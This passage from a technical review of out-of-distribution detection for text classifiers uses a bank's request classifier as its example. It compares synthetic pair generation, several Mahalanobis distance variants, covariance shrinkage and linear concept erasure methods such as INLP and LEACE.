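Image research gives some support for changing content while holding the background fixed. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to replace the main object in a photograph while keeping much of the scene (*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Training on these images gave an AUROC of about 88% on unseen classes that resembled known ones, roughly six points above earlier methods. This may be harder to do with text, because an object usually occupies one region of a picture, while the meaning of a sentence can depend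 on every word and their order.

### Destroying meaning to expose reliance on form

Puli and colleagues use semantic corruptions, which are transformations that remove the meaning of an input but keep its other features. If a model can still predict the label from the corrupted text, it must be using form.

For natural language inference, they shuffled short runs of words within each sentence. "Jon speaks but Bob does not" can become "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which has the same words but opposite implications. They also tried hiding the first sentence of each pair, so the second had nothing to follow from.

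A model trained on the corrupted texts then shows which examples form alone can solve. One way to use it is to weight each training example by

weight = p(y) / p(y | T(x))

where T(x) is the corrupted text and *y* is its correct label. With two equally common labels, an example whose form points to the correct label with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If its form gives the correct label only a 10% chance, the weight is 5. The main model therefore learns mostly from texts whose form is misleading.

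On text, Puli and colleagues used two related corrections that also make the main model focus on such examples. On HANS, the test set of inference pairs with misleading word overlap, the better correction raised BERT's accuracy from 63.6% to 68.4% with shuffling and to 65.2% with the first sentence hidden. Accuracy reached 69.3% when they specified the misleading features directly, so shuffling achieved most of that gain.

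These experiments measured classification rather than novelty detection, and shuffling words wouldn't work the same way on requests to a bank. "Card my daughter add to please" is still understandable because most of its meaning comes from the words themselves, not their order. A corruption for short requests would have to hide the verbs and nouns that identify them.

### Language models as writers of pairs

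A language model can follow instructions that are hard to express as word-replacement rules. In *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) come close to the negative recipe by prompting a model to move a scientific abstract to a different topic while keeping the writing style, structure and approximate length typical of the dataset. They used the rewritten abstracts to test anomaly detectors, not to train an encoder.

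*SALAD* (2025) does use such texts for contrastive training. It identifies the parts of speech that most affect a classifier's accuracy, then prompts a language model with the corresponding words to make a minimal change that reverses the label. The method is designed to make a classifier more robust, and a reversed sentiment label is still a known class. Its negatives could teach an encoder to respond to content, but they don't show that it will respond to content outside the known classes.

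The most direct evidence on novelty detection comes from Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They had Llama 3 70B write out-of-distribution texts and trained a Llama-2 classifier with an additional "none of these" class. When they wanted out-of-distribution texts close to the in-distribution data, they included in-distribution examples in the prompt for Llama 3 to imitate.

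In two of their tests, the ID and OOD texts were different categories of harmful exchange from one collection, BeaverTails. FPR95 was:

| Training | First set of unseen categories | Second set of unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| ID data only, best score | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| ID data and generated OOD texts | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| ID data and real OOD texts | 22.0% | 50.6% |

Generated texts helped a lot, though much less than real examples, and the detector still accepted more than half of the texts from unseen categories. FPR95 was 0% on mathematics and programming problems, which differ from the ID data in both content and form.

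Abbas and colleagues generated synthetic data to match each kind of OOD test, which gave the detector some information about the test inputs in advance. A bank could do the same if it knew which unsupported requests to expect. They also used a classifier's output rather than an embedding distance. None of these papers tests style-varied positives together with meaning-changed negatives on unseen classes using a distance-based detector.

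### When a rewrite changes the label

Both recipes depend on the rewriter changing only what it should. If a supposed positive for "Please block my card" is "card gone, send a new one", the loss trains the encoder to ignore the difference between blocking a card and replacing it. If a supposed negative only rephrases the request, the loss pushes apart two sentences that mean the same thing.

BARLE's published examples include some clear failures. In one, "The film runs on a little longer than it needs to" became "the lawsuit stalled on a price cheaper than it intended to". The rewrite is still labelled "negative" but is hardly an unfavourable review. Duan and colleagues checked their rewrites by comparing the overall distribution of sentiment scores before and after. That check could miss individual errors, because a review that becomes favourable can offset one that becomes unfavourable.

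Language models make subtler errors. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators objected to a rewrite that turned "the family with young kids" into "the family alongside young kids". *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o sometimes produced near-copies and sometimes rewrote too freely. The paper's filter rejects rewrites that share too many or too few characters and words with the original.

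A filter based on surface similarity is a poor fit for the two recipes. It would reject "Lost my card, block it pls" as a positive for a formal letter making the same request, even though the pair is useful because the two share little wording. It also can't show whether a negative's meaning has changed, since replacing "block" with "unblock" leaves the text almost identical to the original.

Asking another language model to check the label is more appropriate, but the checker also makes mistakes. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) compared a model's labels with the dataset's. On unaltered texts, they agreed 95.0% of the time for SST-2 but only 67.5% for the question types in TREC. A filter based on this checker would discard about a third of the TREC questions even if they had not been rewritten.

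Ordinary paraphrase prompts can also prevent the variation that the positives need. The prompt in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) instructs the model to keep the emotional tone exactly, and the one in the sign-language study preserves register. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) uses a prompt for new wording and sentence structure but keeps the length within 15% of the original, and a second prompt checks that the meaning is unchanged. A bank whose customers write both two-word messages and long letters would have to ask explicitly for differences in tone and length.

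Changing a text's meaning to create a negative can also change its style. *iFlip* (2026) repeatedly revises a text until a classifier changes its label, and finds that more reliable label changes require more edits. Each additional edit could also change the style.

### When generated text has its own style

Generated text often has recognisable patterns. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) treats machine-written text as a compact group and human writing as much more dispersed. If every negative is machine-written and every original is human-written, the encoder can separate them by authorship without comparing their meanings. The detector would then treat a real customer's new request as familiar because a person wrote it.

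In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed this shortcut in document search, where a negative is a document that resembles a good answer to a query but doesn't answer it. About 24% of their generated negatives formed clusters that contained only generated negatives.

They then trained a search model on 15 real negatives and three generated ones per query. Adding the generated negatives lowered ranking quality on three of four datasets, for instance from 56.8 to 53.2 out of 100 on TriviaQA. Early in training, each generated negative influenced the loss about as much as a real one, but later it had less than 1% as much influence because the model had learned to recognise generated text. The remaining gradients were still large and increasingly unrelated to finding relevant documents.

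The remedy changes both the writing of the negatives and the training. The language model lists what a document must contain to answer the query, then writes a document that fails exactly one of these requirements, using real documents as style references. This reduced the share of generated negatives in separate clusters from 24% to 3%. An additional loss term spreads the generated negatives over the same range of similarities as the real ones. The TriviaQA score rose to 59.0 with both changes and to 57.6 with the better writing alone. Training only on the better-written negatives left the score near zero on two datasets, so they could not replace real ones.

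Having the same language model write both the positives and the negatives is a sensible precaution for a novelty detector. In the example with two weights, let *c* be a third weight for the marks of machine writing. If the model writes only the negatives, their squared distance from the original is *a*² + *c*², and the encoder can satisfy the margin through *c* alone. If the model also writes the positives, their squared distance is *b*² + *c*², and pulling them closer to the original shrinks *c*.

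This works only if the two sets of rewrites have the same marks, and they may not if the prompts differ. To check, we can use semantic corruption to hide the words that carry the request in both sets, then train a small classifier to tell the positives from the negatives. If the classifier succeeds, the encoder can use the same cues, and the pairs need rewriting. The positives should also include some real messages in different styles, since a language model's imitation of slang is likely to be more uniform than what customers type.

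## Choosing between class-conditional, class-agnostic and relative distances

Changing the distance requires no retraining and can matter almost as much as fine-tuning, as switching to nearest-neighbour distance did for the unseen news classes in Uppaal and colleagues' experiments. Mahalanobis distance has three versions, which use the class labels differently and can rank the same two messages in opposite orders.

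### The formulas

Suppose there are *n* training texts, and text *i* has embedding zᵢ and class c(i). Let μₖ be the average embedding of class *k*, and μ₀ the average of all the training embeddings. The detector also needs two covariance matrices, which record how much the embeddings vary in each direction:

W = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ_c(i))(zᵢ − μ_c(i))ᵀ

T = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ₀)(zᵢ − μ₀)ᵀ

W measures how far texts spread around their own class centre, pooled over all classes. T measures how far they spread around the overall average, so it also includes the gaps between classes. For a new text with embedding *z*, the distances are:

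class-conditional = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ W⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

class-agnostic = (z − μ₀)ᵀ T⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

relative = class-conditional − class-agnostic

nearest-neighbour = ‖ẑ − ẑ₍ₘ₎‖

In the last formula, ẑ is the embedding scaled to length one, as in many nearest-neighbour detectors, and ẑ₍ₘ₎ is the *m*-th closest training embedding. All the Mahalanobis distances are squared. If the directions of the embedding vary independently, a Mahalanobis distance divides the squared difference in each direction by the variance in that direction and sums the results.

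Here a larger value means a more novel text. Papers use different sign conventions, so a copied formula may need its sign flipped. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduced the relative distance and negates it to get a confidence score. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Cowan and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the distances in the opposite order.

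The class-agnostic distance needs no labels, so it is the natural choice when there are no classes. Hofmann and colleagues used it as their Mahalanobis baseline for a summarisation model.

### One axis for topic and one for style

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for topic and one for style. Two equally common classes are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Within each class, the variance is 0.25 along the topic axis and 1 along the style axis. Over all training texts, the topic variance is 0.25 + 3² = 9.25, because each centre lies 3 from the overall average at (0, 0). The style variance is still 1, because both centres have the same style value.

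| Input | Position | Class-conditional | Class-agnostic | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known text | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| Unseen class | (0, 0) | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Known class in a new style | (3, 4) | 16 | 16.97 | −0.97 |

The unseen class lies 3 from the nearest centre along the topic axis, so its class-conditional distance is 3²/0.25 = 36. The text in a new style lies 4 from its centre along the style axis, so its class-conditional distance is 4²/1 = 16 and its class-agnostic distance is 3²/9.25 + 4²/1 = 16.97.

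Class-conditional distance flags both the unseen class and the new style, the unseen class more strongly. Euclidean distance to the nearest centre reverses that order, with 3 for the unseen class and 4 for the new style, because it doesn't account for how much style normally varies. Class-agnostic distance flags only the new style. It scores the unseen class as more familiar than a typical known text because the unseen class lies near the middle of the training data, which in this example is an empty gap between two classes.

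Relative distance detects the new class but not the new style. The style difference adds 16 to both distances and cancels, much as if the style axis had been removed from the embedding. It would also cancel at (3, 40), so a far-domain input that differed from the training data only along this axis would get an ordinary score.

Nearest-neighbour distance also doesn't use labels, but it can detect the gap at (0, 0) because no training texts lie there. However, it weights a step in style the same as a step of equal length in topic.

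The relative distance cancels any direction in which the known classes have the same centre and spread, whether that direction encodes style or meaning. If none of the bank's request types depends on who is involved, it also cancels the direction that distinguishes "my daughter" from "me", and the request to add a daughter to a card looks less new.

### Class-agnostic distance can rank new material backwards

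Class-agnostic distance can fail even when an unseen class is not exactly at the centre of the data. The average squared distance of a group of texts equals the squared distance from the group's centre to the reference centre plus the group's spread around its own centre. A compact group can therefore lie off-centre and still be closer to the reference centre, on average, than the known texts. In the two-axis example, the average class-agnostic distance is 2 for known texts but only 1.03 for texts from the unseen class, which has the same spread as a known class.

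Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found this pattern in real text. The detector summarised each text by nine features of how its representation changed across the layers of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and scored it by its class-agnostic Mahalanobis distance to a few hundred normal texts. With ordinary tweets as ID and hateful tweets of similar length as OOD, the AUROC was 44.4%, so hateful tweets scored as more familiar than ordinary ones more often than not. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features reached 64.4%. With ironic tweets as OOD, the figures were 43.5% and 61.4%. In both cases, the OOD tweets had a more distant centre but were less spread out.

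Mathematically equalising the two groups' spread, without moving their centres, raised the AUROC on hateful tweets to 54.5%. It lowered the AUROC on spam from 74.2% to 63.6%, because the spam messages had been easy to detect partly due to their wide spread. Saghir found no further significant reversals in ten older sets of results. The failure is real but depends on the group, and a practitioner can't predict it from ID data alone.

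### When training has already used the labels

Class-agnostic distance does surprisingly well on fine-tuned encoders, given how badly it can fail. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, the 2021 paper by Podolskiy and colleagues, compared detectors on three datasets of requests to assistants. These are the main class-conditional results, averaged over ten runs, as AUROC / FPR95. The CNN is an older type of network without RoBERTa's pretraining.

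| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 95.2% / 27.8% | 98.1% / 7.8% | 87.1% / 37.8% |
| RoBERTa, highest probability | 97.1% / 12.5% | 99.3% / 1.8% | 95.3% / 18.2% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4% / 7.3% | 99.8% / 1.0% | 97.6% / 11.2% |

SNIPS comes closest to testing for new meaning, because its unseen requests are held-out classes from the same collection. Its results depended heavily on which classes Podolskiy and colleagues held out, and the FPR95 of 11.2% had a standard deviation of 10.5 points. ROSTD is easier partly because its OOD requests are mostly subjective, vague or emotional, so they differ in form as well as meaning.

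Replacing the class-conditional distance with the class-agnostic one changed performance little, and both did far better than Euclidean distance. The class-agnostic distance was also less affected by having less training data, presumably because it estimates one centre instead of 150.

The geometry of the fine-tuned encoder may explain this. The class centres were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.00 on CLINC150 compared with 0.35 for the CNN, and each text lay close to its own centre, at a similarity of 0.96. The known requests therefore varied along only about as many directions as there were classes, and very little in the others. Out-of-scope requests varied more in those other directions, where even a small deviation adds a lot to the Mahalanobis distance because it divides by the variance. The class centres hardly differ there, so it makes little difference whether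 the detector measures from the nearest centre or from the overall average.

The class-agnostic distance relies on these extra directions to detect new classes. If *C* tight classes are spread as evenly as possible, the directions that separate them add about C − 1 to the distance of a typical known text, which is about 1 in the two-class example and about 149 for CLINC150. They add 0 for a text midway between all the classes, so they rank a new class there as less novel than the known ones. The distance detects that class only if the extra directions contribute enough to reverse that ranking.

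Fine-tuning had therefore made class labels largely redundant for computing the distance on these datasets, but the detector still struggled with out-of-scope requests that resembled a known class. For example, CLINC150 has a known class for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as a member of it. Podolskiy and colleagues say the greatest remaining difficulty arises when an assistant supports only one of two related actions. Some of the other errors were faults in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast labelled as out of scope.

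### What the relative distance removes

In an untuned encoder, the class centres are close together compared with the spread of each class, so the class-conditional distance consists mostly of variation unrelated to class. Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. In the first dimension, two known classes have centres at −1 and 1, and unseen texts have centres at −3 and 3. The other dimensions have the same distribution for known and unseen texts. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension.

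The first dimension separates the groups almost perfectly and adds about 2²/0.25² = 64 to the class-conditional distance of an unseen text. But the other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to the distance of every text, give or take 45. The gap between the distances of an unseen text and a known text therefore averages about 64, with a standard deviation of about 66, which implies an AUROC of roughly 83%. Ren and colleagues measured 83.13%. The relative distance, which cancels the contribution of these shared dimensions, reached 100%.

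The same thing would happen to the 36 points that revealed the unseen class in the two-axis example. In a 768-dimensional embedding with one topic axis and 767 shared ones, chance alone would make ordinary texts differ by about 39 points.

The real text data fit this account. On CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, the AUROC in 2021 was:

| Encoder | Class-conditional | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, untuned | 75.48% | 91.98% |
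| BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% |

Switching from the class-conditional to the relative distance gave about three-quarters of the improvement that fine-tuning gave, without any training. After fine-tuning, the relative distance was no better than the class-conditional one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed the disruptive shared features.

Fine-tuning does not always do this. They also fine-tuned a BERT-style model to recognise bacteria from DNA sequences and tested it on kinds it had not seen. The class-conditional distance reached an AUROC of 77.5% early in training but fell to 55.9% by the end, when the relative distance scored 72.0%. This gives some reason to compute both distances when fine-tuning for a long time.

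Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many pretrained vision models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The relative distance also helped there in most settings, and it helped most with models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Nobody appears to have repeated the CLINC150 comparison on a current text embedding model.

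The relative distance also has a probabilistic interpretation. Apart from a constant, it equals

2 log [ p₀(z) / maxₖ pₖ(z) ]

where pₖ is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution fitted to class *k* and p₀ is one fitted to all the training texts. A text scores high when the general background explains it better than any single class does. Linderman and colleagues show that this closely tracks the odds that a text belongs to a new class, provided that known classes are tight compared with the gaps between them, have many examples each, and have centres that follow the background distribution.

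The argument also assumes that the centres of new classes are distributed like those of the known classes. This might be true of a new type of banking request, but it probably isn't true of a film review sent to the bank, so we can't rely on the argument for far-domain inputs.

In practice, the cancellation is incomplete and the loss can be small. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both distances on image classifiers. With ConvNeXtV2-B, the relative distance lowered FPR95 on photographs of unseen object classes from 30.3% to 28.1%, but raised it on photographs of textures from 30.4% to 33.2%. With SwinV2-B, it was better on four of the five OOD datasets and equal on the fifth.

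### The length of the embedding

An embedding's length can distort its Mahalanobis distance in ways unrelated to novelty. Müller and Hein found that embedding lengths in many image classifiers varied far more than they would under a Gaussian model. Images with short embeddings got low novelty scores whether they were familiar or not, so detectors often accepted plain black images and other simple patterns that should be easy to reject.

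Their remedy is to scale every embedding to length one before computing the centres, the covariance and the distance. Averaged over 44 image models and five OOD datasets, the FPR95 figures were:

| Distance | Original embeddings | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Scaling the embeddings improved the class-conditional distance enough for it to outperform the relative distance. The exceptions were mostly models whose embedding lengths were already well behaved. Nearest-neighbour distance, which already uses scaled embeddings, had an FPR95 of 48.9%.

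That may also be true of fine-tuned text encoders. The class centres in Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa differed in length by only about 1% on CLINC150, although the vectors for individual texts could vary more in length. Many current embedding models already produce vectors of length one, so scaling them to that length changes nothing.

Scaling can also discard useful information. In the two-axis example, it would move an unseen request at (0.3, 0) to the same point as a typical known one at (3, 0). As a compromise, Janiak and colleagues, who also tested only images, propose dividing the embedding by its length raised to an adjustable power. The best power varied with the model and the dataset, and they choose it from ID data alone.

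### Using the distances to all the classes

The class-conditional distance keeps only the distance to the nearest class and discards the rest. *MahaVar* (2026), another study of images, makes use of the others. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the rest, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. An unfamiliar one is more often moderately far from every class. With larger values meaning more novel, the score is

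minₖ Dₖ − α Varₖ(Dₖ)

where Dₖ is the Mahalanobis distance to class *k*, computed on embeddings of length one, and α sets the weight of the variance.

In the two-axis example, ignoring the scaling, the unseen class is 36 from both centres, so the variance is 0. The typical known text has distances of 0 and 144, and the known text in a new style has distances of 16 and 160. Both pairs have a variance of 5,184. Adding the same amount to every Dₖ leaves the variance unchanged, so the variance term, like the relative distance, does not respond to style, but the first term still does.

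Averaged over three ImageNet models, adding the variance term raised AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64% and lowered FPR95 from 47.42% to 44.74%. The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 59.91%. The AUROC gain was about 1.2 points for the two models with more embedding dimensions than classes and 0.3 points for the one with fewer. A text classifier with 768 dimensions and a few dozen classes would have far more dimensions than classes. But the tests used OOD images to choose α, so a bank would need a substitute, such as known classes held out of training.

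### Too few examples to estimate the covariance

Every Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of a covariance matrix. With 60 training texts, the embeddings can vary in at most 59 directions, so RoBERTa-base's other 709 directions have an estimated variance of zero. The matrix is therefore singular and has no inverse. The usual workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores the directions with zero variance, but an unknown request may stand out in those directions after fine-tuning.

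Talur and colleagues showed in 2023 that this was the main reason for their poor result on ROSTD with five examples per class. They kept the same encoder but estimated the covariance from 30,000 training texts instead of 60. AUROC rose to 98.9%, and FPR95 fell from 75% to 4.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 texts.

A bank with only five examples per class doesn't have 400 texts, but it can use shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

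W_shrunk = (1 − α) W + α v I

Here *v* is the average variance per direction, I is the identity matrix and α, again a different weight, was 0.1. No direction then has zero variance. Talur and colleagues averaged 20 runs with new training samples each time:

| Known classes | AUROC with 5 examples per class, uncorrected → shrunk | AUROC with 10 examples per class, uncorrected → shrunk |
|---|---|---|
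| ROSTD merged into 3 | 71.4% → 94.9% | 87.2% → 96.5% |
| SNIPS, 5 | 76.6% → 90.2% | 85.3% → 90.7% |
| ROSTD, 12 | 85.1% → 94.4% | 94.4% → 97.4% |
| CLINC150, 150 | 94.3% → 94.8% | 96.1% → 96.1% |

The benefit of shrinkage depends on the total number of texts. With five examples per class, shrinkage improved AUROC by more than 23 points for three classes (15 embeddings) but by half a point for 150 classes (750 embeddings).

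The distance corrected with shrinkage beat the classifier's output scores by only about one point on ROSTD and SNIPS, where results varied by about three points between runs, and did slightly worse on CLINC150. Shrinkage therefore improves the distance, but not enough to make it clearly better than the output scores.

Two alternatives worked almost equally well. One keeps only the variance of each embedding dimension and ignores how the dimensions vary together. The other, the Ledoit-Wolf estimator, calculates α from the data. It is still used, for example in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), which applies it to object detectors for images.

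Shrinkage moves a Mahalanobis distance toward a Euclidean one, so too much of it increases the weight of style. In the two-axis example with α = 0.1, the unseen class still scores higher than the new style, at 31.3 against 16.6. With α = 1, the order reverses, and they score 14.4 and 25.6.

Shrinkage can also stop style from cancelling in the relative distance. If we shrink W and T separately with α = 0.1, their style variances no longer match, and the relative distance of the text in a new style rises from −0.97 to 4.3. Anyone who wants style to cancel should therefore recheck the relative distance after correcting the covariance.

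### Directions with very little variance

Even with plenty of data, some estimated variances can be close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies any differences in those directions. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) regard these differences mainly as noise. They argue that an encoder not tuned for a task leaves many of its features unused on the new data. They therefore keep only the highest-variance directions, enough to account for 95% or 99% of the total variance. On image datasets, this beat both ordinary Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. They did not compare it with the relative distance.

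Low-variance directions can hold the most useful information. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) concluded from image classifiers that these directions were critical for detecting anomalies, even though they might not help with classification. This agrees with what Podolskiy and colleagues found in fine-tuned RoBERTa. But when Ren and colleagues used photographs of unseen objects that resembled the known ones, the directions with the most variance best separated the unseen objects from the known ones.

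Janiak and colleagues removed directions one by one from many vision models and found no common pattern. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions, some needed nearly all of them, and one did best mainly with the low-variance ones. Dropping directions is therefore a setting to test on held-out known classes rather than a safe default, and the evidence is against dropping them for a fine-tuned text encoder.

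### Classes with unequal spread

All three Mahalanobis distances assume that every class has the same spread, which is probably untrue of a bank's classes. People report lost cards in many ways, while questions about an account balance are much alike. Suppose the variance along the topic axis is 0.45 for "lost card" and 0.05 for "account balance", which gives a pooled variance of 0.25. A lost-card message two standard deviations from its class centre then has a class-conditional distance of 7.2. An unknown request near the balance class would have to lie six of that class's standard deviations from its centre to score as high. The detector therefore wrongly flags unusual reports of lost cards and accepts unknown requests that resemble balance questions.

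Müller and Hein observed this unevenness in an ImageNet classifier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the familiar images that were wrongly flagged came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. Scaling the feature vectors to length one raised this to 728 classes and made the class variances more alike. Linderman and colleagues also found that the covariances of ImageNet classes differed by more than sampling error could explain.

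Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class would require hundreds of examples per class, or the matrices would again be singular. Linderman and colleagues instead pull each class's covariance estimate toward the pooled matrix, by an amount determined from the data. This improved on existing methods mainly where classes differed in spread and had relatively few examples. The full version could still overfit high-dimensional embeddings, so they also propose simpler versions that ignore covariance between directions.

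A few odd training examples can cause similar trouble. Messages misfiled under "lost card" inflate the pooled variance in the direction of the error, so a new request in that direction looks ordinary. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) addresses this in image classifiers by adjusting the covariance matrix for each input. A bank with a few dozen messages per class could start by reading the training messages furthest from their own class centre.

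## Removing domain and style directions from the embedding

The relative distance cancels style only if the known classes have the same centre and spread along the style direction. If a bank's customers mostly report lost cards by phone and ask about balances in a web chat, the two class centres differ in style as well as topic, so style no longer cancels. A bank that knows the source of each training text can use the sources to find the directions that separate phone from chat, and remove them from the embeddings before it computes any distance. A spoken report of a lost card should then have an embedding similar to that of a typed one.

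Removing domain and style directions is an application of linear concept erasure, which changes embeddings linearly so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute. Researchers developed it largely to remove information about gender and race. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) set out the hypothesis it relies on, which is that a limited set of directions contains all the information about the attribute.

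### Subtracting means and projecting out directions

The mildest method subtracts the average embedding of a source from the embedding of each text in it. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) used this to remove language information from multilingual BERT embeddings, assuming that each embedding is the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. The average mainly reflects features common across a language, such as its function words, because features that vary from sentence to sentence mostly cancel out.

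The method still works on recent models. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to two of them and then matched English items with their counterparts in other languages. Recall@1, the share of searches in which the correct match ranked first, was above 0.999 for both, although matching worked well even before the subtraction.

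The difference between the average embeddings of two styles can reflect topic as well as style. For example, if 60% of phone calls but only 10% of chats concern lost cards, the difference partly encodes lost cards. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using passages paired with their translations, so the content is the same on both sides. It averages the difference between the two embeddings over 533,000 pairs and subtracts the result from the embeddings of documents in the other language. On four multilingual search benchmarks, this raised the average ranking score of multilingual-e5-large from 0.633 to 0.737 out of 1. The gain was below 0.01 for three other current models, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which suggests that some models have little language offset left to remove.

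Subtraction also requires the system to know the source of every new message, and it only moves the sources on top of one another. The direction between them remains in the embedding, so a caller who rambles more than most still looks unusual. Projection deletes that direction. If *d* is the average phone embedding minus the average chat embedding, the new embedding is

z′ = z − [(z·d) / (d·d)] d

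The same formula applies to every message, whatever its source.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), finds its directions with classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the source from the embedding.
2. Delete the direction of the classifier's weight vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

INLP has to repeat the projection because several directions can each partly reveal the source, but it can delete far more than it needs to. A classifier's weight vector generally doesn't point along the difference between the source averages, because it also adjusts for correlations and unequal variances among the features. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, INLP does not find the smallest set of directions to delete. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*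 (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removed the difference between the averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one well-chosen projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can predict the source better than a constant guess if and only if every source has the same average embedding. With the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a source is at least its loss at that source's average embedding. If all sources share the same average, the classifier makes the same prediction there for every source, so its overall loss can't be lower than the loss from always making that prediction.

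Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the embedding and the source label. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) therefore looks for the linear map that achieves zero covariance while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Let *x* be an embedding and *s* its source label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct source and 0 for the others. LEACE chooses a matrix P and a vector *b* to

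minimise E‖Px + b − x‖² subject to Cov(Px + b, s) = 0

The solution has a closed form:

P = I − R⁺ (RC)(RC)⁺ R

b = μ − Pμ

Here μ is the average embedding, C is the covariance between embedding and source, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. R is the pseudoinverse of the square root of the embeddings' covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying by R gives the embeddings equal variance in every direction. The middle factor, (RC)(RC)⁺, picks out the part that correlates with the source. R⁺ returns that part to the original scale, and LEACE then subtracts it from the embedding.

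With *K* sources, LEACE deletes at most *K* − 1 directions. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, it deleted 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left the part of speech partly predictable. Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then only guess the gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

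### Topic and style in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has one number for topic, with variance 4, and one for style, with variance 1, and that the two are uncorrelated. There are two equally common sources, coded as −1 for chat and +1 for phone. With this coding, the covariance *c* between embedding and source is also the average position of the phone texts, and the chat texts average −c. The formula for P becomes

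P = I − c (Σ⁻¹c)ᵀ / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

If c = (0, 0.8), the sources differ only in style. Then Σ⁻¹c = (0, 0.8), and P has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it leaves the topic coordinate unchanged and sets the style coordinate to zero.

If c = (0.8, 0.8), the phone texts also differ in topic. Then Σ⁻¹c = (0.2, 0.8) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 0.8, so P has rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.2, 0.2). The table gives the change in the erased embedding when a message changes by one unit:

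| Change in the message | Sources differ in style only | Sources differ in style and topic |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.2) |
| Style | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.2) |
| Both | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the right-hand column, the embedding records only topic minus style. A familiar request in a new style moves as far as a new request in a familiar style, and a request whose topic and style change equally doesn't move at all. The map still meets its constraint, since the two sources now have the same average. INLP with a least-squares classifier would do even worse. It would first delete the direction (0.2, 0.8), but the remaining direction would still predict the source, so it would delete that too, leaving nothing.

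The bank can reduce the problem by balancing the request types before it fits the map. One way is to weight each text as in the semantic-corruption method, with the source in place of the corrupted text:

weight = p(class) / p(class | source)

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) use weights of this form to train image classifiers. If reports of lost cards are overrepresented among phone calls, each such call gets a smaller weight, so that both sources have the same weighted mix of requests. This works only if every request type occurs in every source.

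### Applying erasure to a Mahalanobis detector

A Mahalanobis detector stays just as sensitive to a style direction after we shrink it. If we multiply every style value by 0.1, the squared difference between a message and its class centre falls by a factor of 100, but so does the variance that divides it. In the earlier two-axis example, the known text in a new style would keep its class-conditional distance of 16. Deleting the axis makes both the difference and the variance zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, but a pseudoinverse skips the direction, so style adds nothing to the distance.

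The full procedure is:

1. Collect texts from at least two sources, label each with its source, and balance the request types.
2. Embed the texts and compute P and *b*. If the detector scales embeddings to length one, do that first, because scaling afterwards can make the source averages differ again.
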